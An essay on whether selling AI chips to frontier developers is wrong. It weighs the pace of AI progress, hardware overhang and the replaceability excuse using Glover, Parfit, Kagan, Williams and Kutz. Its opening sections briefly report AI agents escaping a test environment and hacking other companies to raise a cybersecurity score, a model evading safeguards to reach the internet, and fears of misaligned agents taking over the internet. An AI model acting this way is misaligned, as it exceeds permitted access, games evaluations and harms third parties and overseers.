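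Many people who build these systems share the worry. On 28 July 2026, AI company employees published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 had signed by the next day, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, warns that capabilities could advance beyond developers' ability to understand or control them. It says that society "may need the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

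A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, until then a leading proponent of acceleration, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training and that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare. In September the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter in which the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI urged the companies to slow down together.

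Amodei went further than the employees that month. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called for slower progress now because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents (agents whose aims differ from what their developers intended) might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

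He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the intended aims. When people proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because models were so weak that studying their alignment was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He argues that today's models can teach researchers much more. His case depends on developers doing that work, so a day's delay that nobody uses for safety is worth much less.

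### Pauses and promises since September

According to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after one of them got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. By late November OpenAI had released two new models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that OpenAI also published how its pretraining (the first and most expensive stage of training) had improved over time. It asked other developers to do the same so that the figures could be used to measure the pace of progress.

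On 5 November METR reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, even as its chief executive called for restraint. Anthropic had given METR internal data and access to its researchers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, including that AI was speeding up research by an amount that is hard to measure. Anthropic removed the explanation for the speed-up from the public report, partly because it might show competitors how to go faster.

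On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next flagship model from November until at least January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and that over 100 more employees were following. Smaller experiments continued and will make up for some of the lost time. Later that day Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

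A six-week delay is about 180 times as long as the 5.5 hours in the chip-sale example. But it applies to only one developer, and rivals can keep training, so the frontier as a whole slows by less than six weeks. Still, a developer's decision about when to train can easily matter more than whether it gets one more batch of chips.

Amodei also promised that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called this hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that it would take six more generations of Claude to get from the start of self-improvement to a critical level of capability, so the waits would total only 84 days. The AI Futures Project's version of the rule has a wait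 of perhaps nine months per model.

### The case for speed

Amodei also argues against delay, partly from personal experience. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years and greatly speed up economic growth. If he is right, with every year of delay more people who are ill now will die, and others will stay poor for longer.

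A rough calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. About 170,000 people die each day. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent one in ten of those deaths, so getting it a day sooner would save 17,000 lives. With about 8.2 billion people alive, a day's delay would save just as many lives on average if it reduced the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by

17,000 / 8.2 billion ≈ 2 in a million

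Over a year, that comes to about 0.08 percentage points. People who think a year of careful work would reduce the risk by more than that should prefer the delay, at least on this count. The AI Futures Project gives an example in which it assumes a 75% chance that AI permanently takes control if progress goes at full speed, and about 40% under its preferred regulation. With numbers anywhere near those, delay is clearly better. But someone who puts the total risk at 0.05% should prefer speed, because a delay could reduce the risk by at most 0.05 percentage points.

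The calculation leaves out future generations, and counting them would strengthen the case for caution if the danger is extinction. It also leaves out poverty and the possibility that AI could help prevent other catastrophes, both of which favour speed.

Competition between states is another argument for speed. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and that compute is their main advantage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a complete stop partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But this argument allows some slowing. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers halted, since much of its progress comes from copying American models and methods. It also points out that American companies can't yet protect their models from government hackers, so faster American development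 might give China more capable models to steal.

Chip companies have a commercial interest in fast growth, but Jensen Huang's case for selling to China is mainly about whose chips people use and doesn't settle how quickly models should improve. Anthropic sees the rivalry with China as a reason to keep advanced chips out of the country.

AI executives' support for pacing hasn't yet meant less investment, so their statements are better evidence of what they fear than of what they will do. Altman agreed with Amodei's September essay and promised to give independent evaluators employee-level access, while Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that their companies were still raising large sums to build more capable systems.

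### Would holding back cause a jump later?

Some people who worry about rapid progress still oppose a pause, because they expect a sudden jump when it ends. They call the problem hardware overhang. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Governments or companies hold back large training runs for several years.
2. Meanwhile, chips pile up or get better.
3. When the restriction ends, developers can use all that extra compute for training at once.
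4. Capabilities then rise within months by as much as they would otherwise have risen over years.
5. A sudden rise is more dangerous than a gradual one, because researchers and governments have less time to learn from each model before a stronger one arrives.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, discussed hardware overhang in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In the February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, Altman used the idea to argue for building general AI sooner. He expected shorter timelines to leave less overhang and so make the later stages more gradual. By July 2026 he was talking about pacing. The Hugging Face attack seems to have changed his mind, although it doesn't refute the overhang argument. Amodei has also changed his mind about slowing down, but his objection in 2023 was that nobody could have used the time well.

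The usual reply to the second premise is that chip production follows demand from AI. The forum post *Against "argument from overhang risk"* argues that a pause would lead companies to invest less in designing chips and building factories. This fits how chipmakers plan their factories. But a pause in training would leave much of the demand in place, because developers would still need chips to serve users.

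Better chips could create an overhang even if production stopped growing. A commenter on the post imagined a three-year pause during which Nvidia released three new generations, each four times as good as the last. A billion dollars would then buy 64 times (4³) as much compute. That is probably much too high, since Genewein and colleagues' rate implies an increase of only about 3.4-fold over three years.

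The third and fourth premises assume that developers can use the extra compute quickly, but many improvements have to come in sequence. A developer with ten times as many chips still has to get a much larger training run working, study the result and decide what to try next. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* treats this as a central uncertainty: after a pause, a developer might return to its old rate of progress or catch up to where it would have been.

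Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, looked for similar jumps in other technologies and found none. A reader's comment on the AI Impacts site gives a good reason to be cautious about that result. Most technologies advance through research on the technology itself, which stops during a pause, but AI may depend mainly on compute, which keeps getting cheaper.

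Even if a pause would cause a jump, going ahead at full speed might not prevent one. The companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?* that once a company finishes training a model, it can use the same chips to run large numbers of copies. Those copies might then find better algorithms. On this view, some overhang is a normal result of training large models.

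The argument tells against pausing training much more than against selling fewer chips. Suppose a developer that uses half its compute for research has to cut that share to a tenth. The fivefold cut sets its research compute back by

ln(5) / ln(2.6) ≈ 1.7 years

But the developer still has the other chips, so it can increase its research compute fivefold almost at once if the rule ends. The AI Futures Project calls such compute "dry tinder" and considers it more dangerous under long international agreements than during a short domestic slowdown. If manufacturers had instead made a fifth as many chips, the developer would have no such reserve.

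So the argument gives a chip company little reason to sell more. During a pause in training, extra sales would add to the reserve. A six-week pause adds little by itself, because total compute grows by about 12% in that time at the current rate. One company's refusal also doesn't change the reserve much if another buyer takes the chips.

Withholding finished chips can leave an overhang. For example, Chinese companies could quickly install the H200s stored in Hong Kong if Beijing let the chips in. Selling fewer chips can also leave an overhang if chip design keeps improving, because later buyers get more computing power for their money, but that effect is much weaker.

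### Who gets the compute

A developer can use the same chips to train a stronger model, look for dangerous behaviour in an existing one, or answer customers' questions. The AI Futures Project proposes that the US government require developers to use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research. Companies would have to publish nearly all the results and code from the safety work. Without the publication requirement, a company could easily pass off capabilities research as safety research. Publishing would discourage this because competitors would share the benefit of work the company had paid for.

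Safety research can also make models more capable. In estimating the effect of its proposal, the AI Futures Project assumes that the 25% of compute spent on safety does as much for capabilities as another 5% spent on them directly. By that assumption, a chip used for safety research speeds up capabilities about a fifth as much as one used for capabilities research. But a seller usually can't choose which kind of research its chips add to, because a developer that uses new chips for safety may move older chips from safety to its next model. Selling to an independent safety group avoids this problem, unless developers respond by doing less safety work themselves.

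Which developer gets the chips may matter more than how fast capabilities advance. If Anthropic is more careful than OpenAI, moving chips from OpenAI to Anthropic could reduce the risk without slowing progress.

Amodei defends Anthropic's place at the frontier with a similar argument, which he calls the "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become more interested in the practice. He admits that the strategy works best if Anthropic leads, and that being ahead also "accelerates the field". A sale to Anthropic could therefore lead other companies to take more care and to move faster.

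Every developer can make a version of this argument and will probably believe it. OpenAI's leaders also say that people must remain in control of AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's participation leads others to race and that even its standards are "woefully inadequate". He adds that a company can set an example from second place, and Amodei concedes that this works to some extent. Amodei also acknowledges that Anthropic has had incidents similar to the Hugging Face attack, though less severe.

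A salesperson has an additional reason to think well of a customer, since the commission depends on the sale. The best evidence that a developer deserves this good opinion is behaviour that requires some sacrifice and that outsiders can check. Anthropic's delay is a sacrifice, but outsiders will find it hard to judge how much the delay changes while smaller experiments continue. Access for independent evaluators is easier to verify, but it does little to distinguish Anthropic from OpenAI because both have promised it.

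Who buys the chips also affects whether governments can slow AI down later. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments need to know where AI chips are, and that this gets harder as chips spread to many small buyers. He recommends limiting direct sales to small buyers and giving them access through large cloud companies instead. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a cluster of only a few can run it, so even small untracked clusters could matter if somebody stole a dangerous model.

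Keeping chips easy to inspect can conflict with slowing frontier developers. Selling 1,000 chips to a university may leave fewer for OpenAI, but it also gives inspectors one more site to find. Renting the university time on the same chips in a large data centre would avoid adding that site.

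## Whether "someone else would sell them" is an excuse

Suppose that faster progress is harmful and that a company is about to sell a large batch of chips to a frontier developer. A critic objects, and the company replies that a competitor would make the same sale if it didn't. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. An act is wrong only if it makes things worse than they would otherwise have been.
2. If this company refused, the developer would get the same compute from somebody else.
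3. So the sale doesn't make things worse.
4. So the sale isn't wrong.

The second premise is a claim about the market, and it is often nearly true. In the first refusal example, frontier developers lost only 6 of every 100 chips that a seller withheld. The first premise is an ethical claim, so data on chips cannot settle it.

### What else the argument would excuse

In 1975 the British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this argument in his essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist would rather his country didn't do such research, but he says, correctly, that someone else would take the job. Defenders of British arms sales to South Africa under apartheid made the same point. Glover observes that the argument would also excuse a hired killer or the South African police's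 chief torturer, since somebody will always be willing to do those jobs. Most people reject that conclusion, but consequentialists, who judge acts only by their consequences, find it hard to say where the argument goes wrong.

A common reply is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover draws on the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that this test has to describe the act fully. Described fully, the company is selling chips that a competitor would otherwise sell, and if every company did only that, the result would be much the same as now. Leaving out the competitor changes the answer, but ignoring what others would do can be dangerous. A country might disarm because the world would be better if all countries did, then find that it is the only one and is at the mercy of its enemies.

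Glover accepts the second premise but denies that the third line follows from it. Even if someone else would take the job, accepting it can make things worse overall because each choice has side effects. A scientist who turns down the weapons job may find useful research to do, which the other candidate might never have looked for. His refusal may also make weapons work slightly less respectable among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. These effects can grow, as when a small party's votes persuade other people that it could win. A chip company's public refusal might make the next company's refusal easier, though nobody could say in advance how many refusals it would take to make a difference.

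Side effects aren't always enough to justify refusing. Glover imagines an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects, whose refusal nobody would notice. He accepts that the balance of consequences could then favour taking the job.

### One bean from each plate

A difference too small to notice is still a difference. In Glover's example, 100 armed bandits raid a village where 100 people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's meal. The bandits feel guilty, so when they return a week later and find 100 beans on each plate, each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, and every bandit leaves believing that he has harmed nobody, but the villagers are as hungry as they were after the first raid.

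Glover concludes that where harm comes in degrees, each person is responsible for a fraction of it. He calls this the principle of divisibility. If 100 similar acts together cause one noticeable harm, each act causes a hundredth of it. He contrasts this with an election, where a candidate who is already winning gains nothing from one more vote.

Chip sales can resemble either case. Nobody would notice a model arriving 5.5 hours early, but four or five such deals bring it forward by about a day, and each deal contributes part of that day. If a competitor would have supplied identical chips on the same date, the sale is more like the surplus vote, and divisibility gives no reason to refuse it.

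### Harms that sellers do together

Derek Parfit took up these problems in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The first mistake is to credit each person with a share of what the group achieves. Suppose a hundred miners are trapped, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that saves them. Five people are available, and any one of them could instead save ten other people elsewhere. If all five go to the mine, each can claim a share of twenty lives, which sounds better than ten. But four rescuers were enough, so the ten other people die needlessly. Parfit says each person should compare what happens if they act with what happens if they don't.

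So far, this supports the chip company. The second mistake is to consider only the effects of single acts. In Parfit's example, X and Y both shoot a man, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter made a difference, given what the other did, so by the first premise neither did anything wrong. Parfit finds this absurd and argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. The people responsible are the smallest group who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

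This is a serious objection to the first premise, and it often applies to chip sales. In the earlier illustration, the delays to frontier developers from cancelling each of Nvidia's deals separately added up to 9 days, while Nvidia's complete withdrawal delayed them by 87 days. Looking only at single deals would miss most of their combined effect.

However, X and Y both fired, whereas the competitor in the company's excuse hasn't sold anything yet. In another of Parfit's cases, X has given a man poison that will soon kill him painfully. Y can save a third person's life, but only in a way that also kills the poisoned man immediately and painlessly. Y would never have done this if X hadn't poisoned the man. Parfit thinks Y acts rightly and that X alone is responsible for the death.

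For a chip company, the test is whether it would still sell if its competitors refused. If it would, it belongs to the group whose readiness to sell keeps developers supplied. If it sells only because the others would, it has a better excuse, though Y also had a life to save and the company may be selling only for profit. But two competitors can't both use this excuse. If each would stop as soon as the other did, either could end the sales by refusing first, and the second premise would be false.

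### A small chance of a large effect

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, points out that people usually can't know whether their own act will make a difference. He argues that consequentialists can condemn an act that most likely changes nothing, as long as its expected effect is bad. His example is a shopper who buys a factory-farmed chicken. The butcher orders chickens in crates of 25, so most purchases don't change the order. If the day's sales come to exactly 25, though, every customer made a difference, because with one fewer purchase the butcher wouldn't have ordered another crate. If they come to 67, nobody did, because 66 sales would have led to the same two crates. A shopper who doesn't know the total has a 1-in-25 chance of causing an order for 25 chickens, so the expected effect is

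1/25 × 25 = 1 chicken

The size of the crate doesn't change the expected effect, because a bigger crate makes the chance smaller and the effect larger in the same proportion. The same reasoning applies to the earlier 1-in-49 chance that a deal leads a manufacturer to build a factory sooner.

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, replies that people often know enough to rule out the chance this argument needs. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and gets rid of the rest. Richard would print 5,000 more the next month only if sales passed 18,000. For one purchase to cause one extra T-shirt on average, it would need a 1-in-5,000 chance of taking sales past 18,000. If sales follow a bell curve around 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500, the chance is about 1 in 80 billion, and the expected effect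 of a purchase is about one sixteen-millionth of a T-shirt.

Budolfson says real supply chains have such buffers too. Out-of-date supermarket meat goes into dog food or other animal feed, and ranchers on leased government land tend to raise as many cattle as their permits allow, regardless of how one shopper affects the price.

Chipmakers can't afford Richard's kind of waste, but a shortage can have the same effect as his surplus. When TSMC is already turning orders away, one more order doesn't change how many chips it makes, just as one more T-shirt sale doesn't change Richard's output. Budolfson's argument therefore fits one year's chip output well, but Kagan's fits later output better, because TSMC questions its customers before it decides how much to build, and a gigawatt of new demand is much easier to notice than demand for one chicken. However, the figure of 1 in 49 assumes that nobody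 knows how close the manufacturer is to a decision. If TSMC is already building as fast as it can, the chance is much lower.

Kagan accepts that if the shopper learns that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens that day, the shopper knows the purchase will change nothing, so consequentialists can't condemn it unless it influences other people. A chip company is in a similar position if it knows its customer has a signed backup offer for the same chips on the same date.

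The dispute also covers harms that seem to have no trigger. In one example, a thousand people each control one switch on a torture machine, and no single switch makes a difference the victim can feel. Kagan says such a case would be a serious problem for consequentialists, but he argues that it is impossible. If asked about pain, the victim would answer "no" with every switch off and "yes" with all of them on, so the answer must change at some switch. According to Budolfson, the philosopher Julia Nefsky raised important objections to the claim that every case of this kind contains a threshold. Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, also rejects that claim. He adds that expected value can't handle some cases that do have thresholds, because they involve infinities. For example, if extinction were infinitely bad, any chance of causing it would have the same infinite expected harm,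 and selling ten chips would look as bad as selling a million.

Nefsky distinguishes two ways to answer people who say that their own act makes no difference. One is to show that it might make a difference, as Kagan tries to do. The other, which Nefsky chooses, is to find a reason for acting that doesn't depend on making a difference. She argues that people can help to bring about a result as long as their contribution isn't superfluous. Roughly, a contribution isn't superfluous if the result could still fail because too few people contribute.

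By this standard, a company that refuses to sell can help bring about an industry-wide refusal even if its own refusal delays nothing, provided it has some reason to think that other companies might join. Walsh accepts that individuals can contribute in Nefsky's sense but doubts that this is enough to create an obligation. A consequentialist can add that if the others never join, the company has only given up the sale.

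### George and the keener chemist

Bernard Williams, another British philosopher, rejected the first premise in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). He imagined George, a chemist in poor health with small children, who can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such research, but if he refuses, the job will probably go to a chemist without his scruples who will advance the research faster.

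George would have a better excuse than the chip company, because his taking the job would slow the weapons research. A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much they improve people's lives overall, should therefore tell him to take it. Williams objected that this treats George as a mere channel for producing good results. It asks him to drop the commitments he has built his life around whenever other people's plans make that useful, and so to lose what Williams called his integrity. Williams also argued that people are especially responsible for what they do themselves, more than for what they fail to prevent others from doing.

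A chip salesperson could face a similar choice. Suppose a competitor would scatter the chips among small sites that inspectors can't find, while the salesperson's company would keep them in one large data centre. Refusing the deal would then make things worse. Williams's argument would still give a salesperson who deeply opposes frontier AI a reason to decline. It gives a much weaker reason to a company that has no such convictions and would refuse only to protect its reputation.

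Glover's reply concerns another of Williams's examples, in which soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives and offer to free nineteen if a visitor shoots one. Glover thinks a visitor who refuses in order to keep his integrity cares too much about his own virtue and lets others suffer for it. He compares the visitor to an old woman in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*. An angel is pulling her out of a lake of fire by an onion she once gave to a beggar. When other sinners grab hold, she kicks them away because the onion is hers, and it breaks.

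Glover also separates judging acts from judging people. We may admire somebody who can't bring himself to shoot, because a horror of killing is usually a good trait, and still think he decided wrongly. Similarly, a consequentialist could admire George for refusing and advise the next chemist to accept. This reply is persuasive when nineteen lives depend on the decision. Consequentialists have much less reason to criticize someone for wanting to keep their hands clean when refusing does little or no harm to others, as in an ordinary chip sale that another seller would make anyway.

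### Complicity without making a difference

In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher of law Christopher Kutz gives a different reason for rejecting the first premise. He argues that people are accountable for what a group does if they intentionally do their share of it, whatever difference their share makes. One of his examples is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many bombers took part that no single crew member made a noticeable difference to the destruction.

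A developer's own engineers fit this description easily. An ordinary chip seller fits it less well, because it may know what the customer is doing without caring whether the project succeeds. Amazon has invested in Anthropic and supplies data centres to train Anthropic's models, so it is closer to being a participant than a distributor that ships a few servers is.

Consequentialists can agree that blaming everyone who takes part is useful, since it discourages people from joining harmful projects. They will add that blame comes afterwards, while someone still deciding whether to take part needs to know whom refusing would help. Kutz's supporters can answer that the victims can fairly hold every participant accountable, including replaceable ones whose refusal would have saved nobody.

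In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree. They consider how bad the main wrong is, how freely and knowingly the helper contributes, how central the contribution is, and how far the helper shares the wrongdoer's purpose. The table applies these criteria to selling a large cluster to a frontier developer.

| Criterion | The chip sale |
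|---|---|
| Badness of the wrong | Disputed. If the developer does nothing wrong, there is nothing to be complicit in. |
| Voluntariness | High for a company with other customers waiting, lower for an employee who badly needs the job. |
| Knowledge | The seller usually knows who the customer is and what the chips are for. It may sincerely doubt that the project is wrong. |
| Centrality | High for a huge site with fast connections between its chips, low for a few hundred rented H100s. |
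| Shared purpose | Low for a seller that only wants payment, higher for one that also owns part of the developer. |

If someone else would sell the chips or computing power, a seller's contribution may be less central, which can reduce the seller's blame. It doesn't remove it, because Lepora and Goodin also count contributions that could have turned out to be essential.

A consequentialist may suspect that these criteria matter only because they predict effects, since sellers who supply the central part of a project, and who know and share its aims, are usually harder to replace. The views differ about a seller who is closely involved but easy to replace, because the consequentialist sees no harm that the seller's refusal would prevent.

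Budolfson makes a related objection to the view that people are complicit when they support wrongdoers. If one purchase doesn't change a factory farm's revenue, he argues, it doesn't support the farm. By the same reasoning, a chip seller hardly supports a developer that could get identical chips elsewhere at the same price. The objection doesn't apply to Kutz's account, in which people are complicit because they take part in a wrong, whether or not they benefit anyone. In practice, a large deal also benefits the developer, which would otherwise face a delay, a higher price or a smaller cluster.

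### Arms dealers and Joseph Rotblat

Arms dealers are the most familiar users of this excuse, and their market resembles the chip market in some ways. If one country refuses to sell, the buyer may go to another supplier, so governments try to act together. In 1977, the United Nations Security Council made an arms embargo on South Africa compulsory for all member states. South Africa responded partly by expanding its own arms industry, much as China has supported Huawei.

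The comparison fails because the products have different uses. Weapons are for killing or threatening people, even when the cause is just, while most AI chips are used for things other than developing frontier AI. The five largest frontier developers used under two-fifths of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and if about half of that went to serving customers, their research and training took roughly a fifth of the total. This defends the chip trade in general, but it is a weaker defense for a seller whose contract names a frontier developer as the customer, because that seller knows where the chips are going.

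Whether the buyer does wrong is also much less clear. Few people would now defend arming the apartheid government, but thoughtful people who fear advanced AI still disagree about whether a careful developer should build it, and some of them work for one. Even the ethics of arms sales depend on the buyer, since many people approve of selling weapons to a country defending itself against invasion. A critic of chip sales therefore has to show that the developer is doing wrong before the comparison with arms dealers has much force.

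Joseph Rotblat is an encouraging example for people who refuse. He was a Polish-born physicist who joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb, because he feared that Germany would build one first. When it became clear in late 1944 that Germany wouldn't, he left. Security officers falsely accused him of meeting Soviet agents. He didn't expect his departure to affect the project, and the first bomb exploded in July 1945. But he later helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control, and he shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Pugwash.

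Rotblat's later work is the kind of side effect that Glover thought people overlook. But it is weak evidence about what a typical refusal achieves, because people remember him for his success and forget those who left harmful jobs and had no further influence. Many scientists who stayed until the end of the war also campaigned for nuclear arms control afterwards, so leaving wasn't the only route to influence.

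Rotblat's situation also differed from a chip seller's. He was working directly on a bomb, while the seller supplies a product with many uses to a customer whose project may turn out well. His reason for taking part had clearly expired. A seller who supplies American developers because China might otherwise lead can't point to a comparable moment, since that competition continues. But Rotblat's example suggests it would be useful for such a seller to decide in advance what would make the reason lapse.

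### Two sales compared

Suppose that faster progress is harmful and that developers are wrong to pursue it. Suppose also that one sale changes nothing, because a competitor would otherwise deliver identical chips on the same day, while another sale brings capabilities forward by 5.5 hours.

| View | The sale that changes nothing | The sale that adds 5.5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Glover | Permissible, unless side effects make it harmful | Wrong if the harm outweighs the sale's benefits |
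| Kagan | Permissible if the seller knows that it changes nothing | Wrong if the expected harm outweighs the expected benefits |
| Parfit | Possibly wrong, as one of a set of sales that together do harm | Possibly wrong for that reason and for its own effect |
| Williams | A person with deep objections may refuse | The same, with the harm as a further reason |
| Kutz | The seller is accountable if it means to take part | The same, since the size of the difference doesn't matter |
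| Lepora and Goodin | Some blame, if the sale could have been essential | More blame, because the contribution is more central |

The disagreement about the first sale is over the first premise, and better data won't resolve it. The second sale has effects that even a strict consequentialist would weigh, and they can be surprisingly large.

After two years, the lead of 5.5 hours has shrunk to about 50 minutes. Suppose advanced AI arrives then, and a full year's delay would have cut the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. If every minute of that year is equally useful, losing 50 of them raises the risk by about one in a million. With 8.2 billion people alive, that is about 7,800 expected deaths. Parfit thought it a mistake to ignore chances this small when the stakes are high, and gave the example of a nuclear engineer who faces a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million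 people.

The sale also brings the benefits of AI 50 minutes sooner. If advanced AI would prevent one in ten deaths, as assumed earlier, that saves about 590 lives, but the sale still does far more harm than good. It would do more good than harm if a year's delay reduced the risk by less than about 0.08 percentage points, the break-even figure calculated earlier.

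## Judging a sales job at a chip or cloud company

If someone turns down a sales job at a chip company, the company still has the same chips and customers, and it usually hires another candidate. The effect of taking the job is therefore the difference between what that person does in it and what the other candidate would have done. It also depends on where each of them would otherwise have worked.

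### The next candidate

The philosopher William MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, gives the example of Sophie, who is considering a job with a charity. If she would save ten lives a week and the next candidate would save nine, her taking the job saves one extra life a week. The same subtraction works for harm. If the next candidate for a sales job would have closed 95% of the same business, then

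effect of the salesperson = effect of the deal × (1 − 0.95)

With fixed supply, the earlier deal for 61,000 H100-equivalents brought capabilities forward by 5.5 hours, so the salesperson's share is about 17 minutes. The table also covers a deal that creates lasting new demand.

| Share the next candidate would have closed | Fixed supply | New chips available at once | New chips two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
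| 95% | 17 minutes | 3 hours | 27 minutes |
| 80% | 1.1 hours | 12 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 50% | 2.7 hours | 1.3 days | 4.5 hours |

Nobody seems to have measured that share, and the 95% is a guess. The deal is also far larger than most, at about $1.6 billion if each H200 costs the reported $27,000. At that price, someone who sells $50 million of chips a year sells about 1,850 of them. Under the same assumptions that gave 17 minutes, a year of that work would bring AI forward by about 30 seconds.

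80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, sometimes suggested that a person's direct impact in a job is typically near zero because someone else would otherwise do it, and used this as a partial defence of taking potentially harmful jobs. It apologised for oversimplifying in *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015). An employer may not find anybody else at the same salary, and the person it chose is probably better than the runner-up, perhaps by a lot. Even if the true effect is only half of the apparent one, taking a very harmful job still does a lot of harm.

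These corrections matter less when the product is sold out, because customers will still order if an account manager's job stays vacant for three months, and a colleague can handle the contracts. They matter more when somebody has to talk a reluctant customer into buying. Applicants can learn something by asking the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire them, as 80,000 Hours suggests.

### Where the other candidates go

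Suppose Ruth takes a sales job at Nvidia. Tom, the runner-up, joins a neocloud instead, and the person he displaces there goes to sell accounting software. Comparing Ruth with Tom covers only the first step in this chain. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, calls the chain the "Iteration Effect" and argues that a proper analysis has to consider every step.

If the industry has a fixed number of sales jobs and plenty of qualified applicants, Ruth's arrival eventually pushes somebody else out, probably somebody less suited to the work. If companies can't fill their vacancies, nobody has to leave and the industry gains a salesperson. Tom might then fill a job that would have stayed empty, at a neocloud with idle machines to rent out. Ruth could then add more compute by freeing Tom for that job than through her own sales.

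Ruth's old employer also has to replace her. If she was unusually good at selling hospital equipment, hospitals lose something when she leaves. The loss may not matter much if she sold advertising.

### Selling a product that is sold out

During a shortage, much of an account manager's work is probably scheduling. Running the queue that Jensen Huang described means collecting customers' forecasts, chasing their purchase orders, checking whether their buildings have power, and explaining why the chips are late. In February 2024 Huang also said that Nvidia tried "to avoid allocating unnecessarily", according to Fortune (2024), so staff presumably had to judge whether customers needed what they had asked for.

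Even senior employees couldn't get chips released. Bryan Catanzaro, an Nvidia vice-president whose team builds the company's own AI models, told Fortune (2026) that Huang would say, "I'm sorry, Bryan, but those are sold." An account manager is unlikely to have more success. Sales staff also may not have had much freedom in what they said. According to *CEO Jensen Huang Runs Nvidia With a Strong Hand*, Huang reviewed what sales representatives planned to tell even relatively small potential customers. His successors may be less strict.

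An account manager has some influence over later supply through forecasts, which manufacturers use to plan factories. But a replacement would ask the same customers about the same plans and probably get similar answers.

Few current or former employees of chip and cloud companies seem to have written about the ethics of selling compute, and nobody seems to have published figures on how much difference a good account manager makes.

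### Five roles compared

The table gives one example of what a person in each role might do, and its effect before subtracting what a replacement would have done. The examples differ in size, so the ranking is rough.

| Role | Example | Effect on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Account manager for a sold-out chip | Closes the deal for 61,000 H100-equivalents | 5.5 hours sooner |
| Seller of idle cloud capacity or a challenger brand | Rents 50,000 idle H200s to a frontier developer a month sooner | 6 hours sooner |
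| Engineer who helps customers use their chips | Gets 1% more work out of all OpenAI's chips | 1.1 days sooner |
| Negotiator of financing or factory commitments | Gets a factory making 2 million H100-equivalents a year to open a month sooner | 1.5 days sooner, two years later |
| Executive who sets allocation | Sends a tenth of the chips meant for frontier developers to other buyers | 4.7 days later |

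The account manager is the easiest to replace, because the next customer is already waiting. Selling idle capacity takes more persuasion. If a replacement would have achieved 80% of the improvement, the seller's effect is a little over an hour, compared with the account manager's 17 minutes. The seller's figure holds only if the tenant is a frontier developer and the machines, or the challenger's chips, would otherwise have gone unused.

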